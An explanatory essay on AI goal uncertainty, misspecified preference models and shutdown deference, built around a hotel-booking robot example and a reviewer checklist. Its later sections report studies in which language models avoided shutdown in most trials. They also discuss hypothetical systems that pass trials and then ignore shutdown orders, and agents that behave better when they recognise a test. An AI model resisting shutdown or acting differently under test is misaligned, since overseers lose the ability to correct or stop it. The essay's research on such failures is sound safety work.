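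Suppose Rob's model of Alice's preferences includes only price, and allows that she may like low prices or high ones. Whatever weight the model gives to price, the mid-priced hotel of three can never be the single best. If Alice actually chooses by distance from her sister, and distance is unrelated to price, she orders the mid-priced hotel a third of the time. The chance that none of her ten trial orders is for that hotel is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%, so Rob will almost certainly notice that his model is missing something.

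If Rob also represents quiet, each of the three hotels comes first under some pair of weights, unless they lie on a straight line when he plots price against quiet. Every order then passes the test, although Rob still knows nothing about the sister. In general, n options can all pass once a robot has n − 1 features, barring similar coincidences. The test therefore works only when people choose from long lists, and it gets weaker as designers add features.

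Carey objects that a robot can pass the trial even when its model of its own actions is wrong. Suppose Rob's software treats the Garden's quiet rooms and its rooms over the bar as the same item, and always books one over the bar when Rob chooses for himself. Alice orders a quiet room ten times. Rob sees ten orders for the Garden, can explain them all, and ends the trial. From then on, he books her rooms over the bar. If the software likewise treated shutting down and some other action as the same, Rob could pass the trial and then ignore shutdown orders forever.

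A reviewer could catch this fault by comparing Alice's requests with the hotel's invoices, but Rob can't because his records don't show the difference.

### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot estimate how well it can explain each piece of feedback. They use the noisily rational model, in which β represents reliability, so a high β means that the robot can explain the feedback well. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one infers it together with the weights on the robot's features. It keeps the overall size of the weights fixed so that a change in β can't be mistaken for a change in their scale.

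If a person's action makes sense under some set of weights, the robot assigns a high β to those weights. If the action looks close to random under every set, β is low throughout, and the robot can raise a flag:

flag if, for every set of weights θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε

The researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β for the correct weights. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the model did not include, β was low for every hypothesis.

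The method had more trouble when the person was in a different position and the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some paths ignored the laptop, and for those the robot correctly reported low confidence. But some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Rob would make the same mistake with the Alice who wants to be near her sister. As long as the hotel near her sister is also the quiet one, her choices look like those of a reliable person who wants quiet.

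With a different calculation, the robot can judge a physical push while it is moving. It works out how the push changed the features it knows about, then compares the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on those features. Suppose someone pushes the arm sideways and the cup also drops slightly. A light downward push would have lowered the cup with much less effort, so the person was probably correcting something else, and the robot learns little from the push.

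In a study with 12 participants, the robot's features could express the correction required in half the tasks but not in the other half. In the tasks where they could not, the robot that judged each push ended up significantly closer to the right behaviour than one that learned equally from every push. In the other tasks, the difference was not significant. Participants reported less unintended learning with the robot that judged each push, but they did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

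Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of the human. If Alice's choices look random, she may want something Rob doesn't represent, or she may be choosing in a way he doesn't expect. A richer hypothesis space makes either problem harder to detect, because some hypothesis can usually explain any single action. The robot then needs many varied examples to find that no single hypothesis explains them all.

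A system's response to a problem matters as much as detecting it. The researchers suggest that a robot could stop and ask or, in some settings, dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. Dismissing corrections would be dangerous in an assistant that has misunderstood its user. If Alice tells Rob to book the Station for a reason he can't work out, he should leave his beliefs about her unchanged but still book it.

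### Wider hypotheses and slower updating

Once designers know that a model is wrong, they can add hypotheses. Suppose Rob had considered acceptance rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and had started by treating them as equally likely. After the same 50 proposals, he would give 62% probability to the true rate of 70%, 21% to 60% and 15% to 80%. He would be much less certain than he was with two hypotheses, but much closer to the truth. If a room were about to sell out and an unwanted booking would lose her 4 points, he would correctly decide not to book it.

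This repair was easy because the missing hypothesis lay between two existing ones. Designers who don't know that Alice has a sister in town can't find the missing hypothesis that way. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to a more expressive set of hypotheses when its current set can't explain what people do, though this would require more data and computation. The robot would also have more hypotheses to distinguish.

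Designers can instead make Rob learn more slowly. Grünwald and van Ommen, who found that a Bayesian posterior can drift away from the best available hypothesis, propose a learning rate η between 0 and 1:

P(r | data) is proportional to P(r) · P(data | r)^η

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With η = 0.1, ten observations count as one. After the 50 proposals, Rob's odds for the 90% hypothesis would be 2.5 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1, and he would predict an acceptance rate of 73%, which is close to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η by testing how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict each new observation, and report encouraging results in simulations.

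A fixed learning rate only delays Rob's mistake, and after 500 proposals he is back to odds of 10,000 to 1. It also doesn't make him easier to correct. Each refusal moves him a tenth as far as before, but he has a tenth as far to go, so Alice still has to refuse five times in a row after the first 50 proposals. To make him easier to correct, designers would have to give recent answers more weight than old ones, but then he would never become fully certain of anything, even when his model was right.

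### Caution where the hypotheses disagree

An agent that still has several hypotheses can favour actions that do reasonably well under all of them. Suppose Rob thinks it 70% likely that Alice wants quiet and 30% likely that she wants luxury. A silent, plain guesthouse is worth 3 to her if she wants quiet and 0 if she wants luxury, an average of 2.1. The Garden, which is both quiet and luxurious, is worth 2 either way. Rob books the guesthouse if he maximises the average, but if he is cautious and chooses the option with the best worst case, he books the Garden. He then gives up 0.1 points on average to avoid a 30% chance of a night worth nothing to her.

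Losey and O'Malley built similar caution into a robot that learns from physical corrections. According to Bobu and colleagues, the robot plans for the features whose weights it is confident about and avoids those it is uncertain about.

Worst cases are hard to compare because Rob can't learn the overall level of Alice's scores from her choices. If his designers had added 5 points to every score under the luxury hypothesis, the guesthouse's worst case would have been 3 and the Garden's would still have been 2, so the cautious Rob would have booked the guesthouse. The designers can avoid this by having Rob measure each option's gain over a fixed fallback, such as the hotel Alice would have booked for herself, because the extra 5 points then cancel out.

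Caution also doesn't protect against an error that all the hypotheses share. If the Garden were across town from Alice's sister, the AI would still recommend it under both hypotheses. Their agreement would be no more reassuring than agreement among reward models trained on the same flawed feedback.

### Goal uncertainty at scale

The most ambitious test of explicit uncertainty with real people so far is the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, starts each house without access to the design. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then simulates possible sequences of moves and uses these predictions to estimate how well each would turn out. The person and the assistant share a score, which rises by one point for each correct placement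 or removal of a block and falls by one for each incorrect one.

The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had to learn prediction and action together. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero solved this by separating the two tasks. In simulations, a human model needed 245 actions on average to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house.

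In a later study, sixteen people each built the same house once for practice and four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

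These results count against the view that systems with explicit uncertainty about goals are too hard to build outside toy problems. They are much weaker evidence about whether such a system would learn what people really want, because the researchers gave each participant a house to copy and the assistant could represent any arrangement of blocks, so the true goal was always among its hypotheses. The comparison did not include a full RLHF system, because that method doesn't fit the game easily. The game also has no off switch, so the researchers couldn't test whether the assistant would accept a shutdown.

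### Deference that doesn't depend on beliefs

Some errors will get past all these checks. Designers may therefore want a means of stopping the system that works whatever it believes.

The most direct way to limit the damage is to hard-code obedience to shutdown orders. The main objection is that a faulty system will avoid the switch if it can, as in Carey's games. Carey replies that the system should also have a slight incentive to keep its small, verified shutdown module, even when its prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. He thinks such systems could be described within an assistance game, but leaves open how to design one.

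To remove Rob's incentive to evade a shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no gain on the task can justify disobeying it. With a fixed penalty of 100 points, Rob would still evade a shutdown whenever the task was worth more than 100. They note that such a priority is hard to learn from people's choices, so designers would probably have to build it in. The designers would also have to make sure that Rob recognises everything that counts as evading a shutdown.

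Another approach is to change what the agent prefers. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when this means giving up something else they value. As a remedy, Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. Such an agent would prefer a good two-day run to a bad two-day run but would have no preference between a two-day run and a five-day run, so it would have no reason to give anything up to run longer.

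Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained this way in 2026. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where a button could lengthen the game. The researchers wanted each agent to choose at random among the available lengths and then collect as many coins as possible within that length. The agents came close to the ideal on both counts.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much performance. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100 coins, while an agent that chooses between the lengths at random averages 50.5. The gap can grow without limit. Thorstad adds that Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem, since their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with others whose runs last equally long.

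A defender can reply that this loss arises only when the agent controls how long it runs, a kind of control designers want to take away. If Alice wants Rob to keep working, she can extend his run herself. This reply is convincing for a hotel assistant, but less so for a system that must often protect itself from accidents to do its job.

Designers have to test whatever approach they choose. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models at the time avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a later test by Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models complied every time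 once they were told exactly how to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models in the original experiment resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over the user's messages. Because results depend so much on how the instructions are given, a test of a single wording is weak evidence either way.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test agents on more varied work. It inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents carrying out tasks, and the agent can verify the request before deciding whether to stop. The paper also examines the reasons agents give for carrying on and how easily the tests can be recognised as tests, since an agent that spots a test may behave better than it would in use.

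### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer should take these steps in order, because a failure at an early step undermines the evidence from later ones.

1. Ask for the hypothesis space, the prior and the human model in writing, along with everything the system treats as certain. If it keeps only a single best estimate, uncertainty can't give it a reason to defer.
2. Ask for its predictions of behaviour that it did not learn from, scored against a simple baseline. The test data should include whole situations that the designers held back, and long stretches of behaviour as well as single choices.
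3. Ask for examples of rival reward functions that fit the feedback equally well but would lead to different actions, and for the questions or environments that the designers used to separate them.
4. Ask for a record of corrections that no hypothesis explained, and of what the system did next. Have testers act on a preference that the designers left out, and see whether the system notices.
5. Ask for evidence about the human model from another source, such as ratings that people gave after they had lived with the result. If the feedback came from many people, ask for results by group and for a description of what each evaluator could see.
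6. Ask for shutdown tests on copies of the system that are confident and wrong, including some with deliberate errors in the reward function. The tests should vary the task and the wording of the request.
7. Ask how people can stop the system if every earlier check has missed something. The evidence should include the verified code of the shutdown mechanism and the results of serious attempts to make the system get around it.
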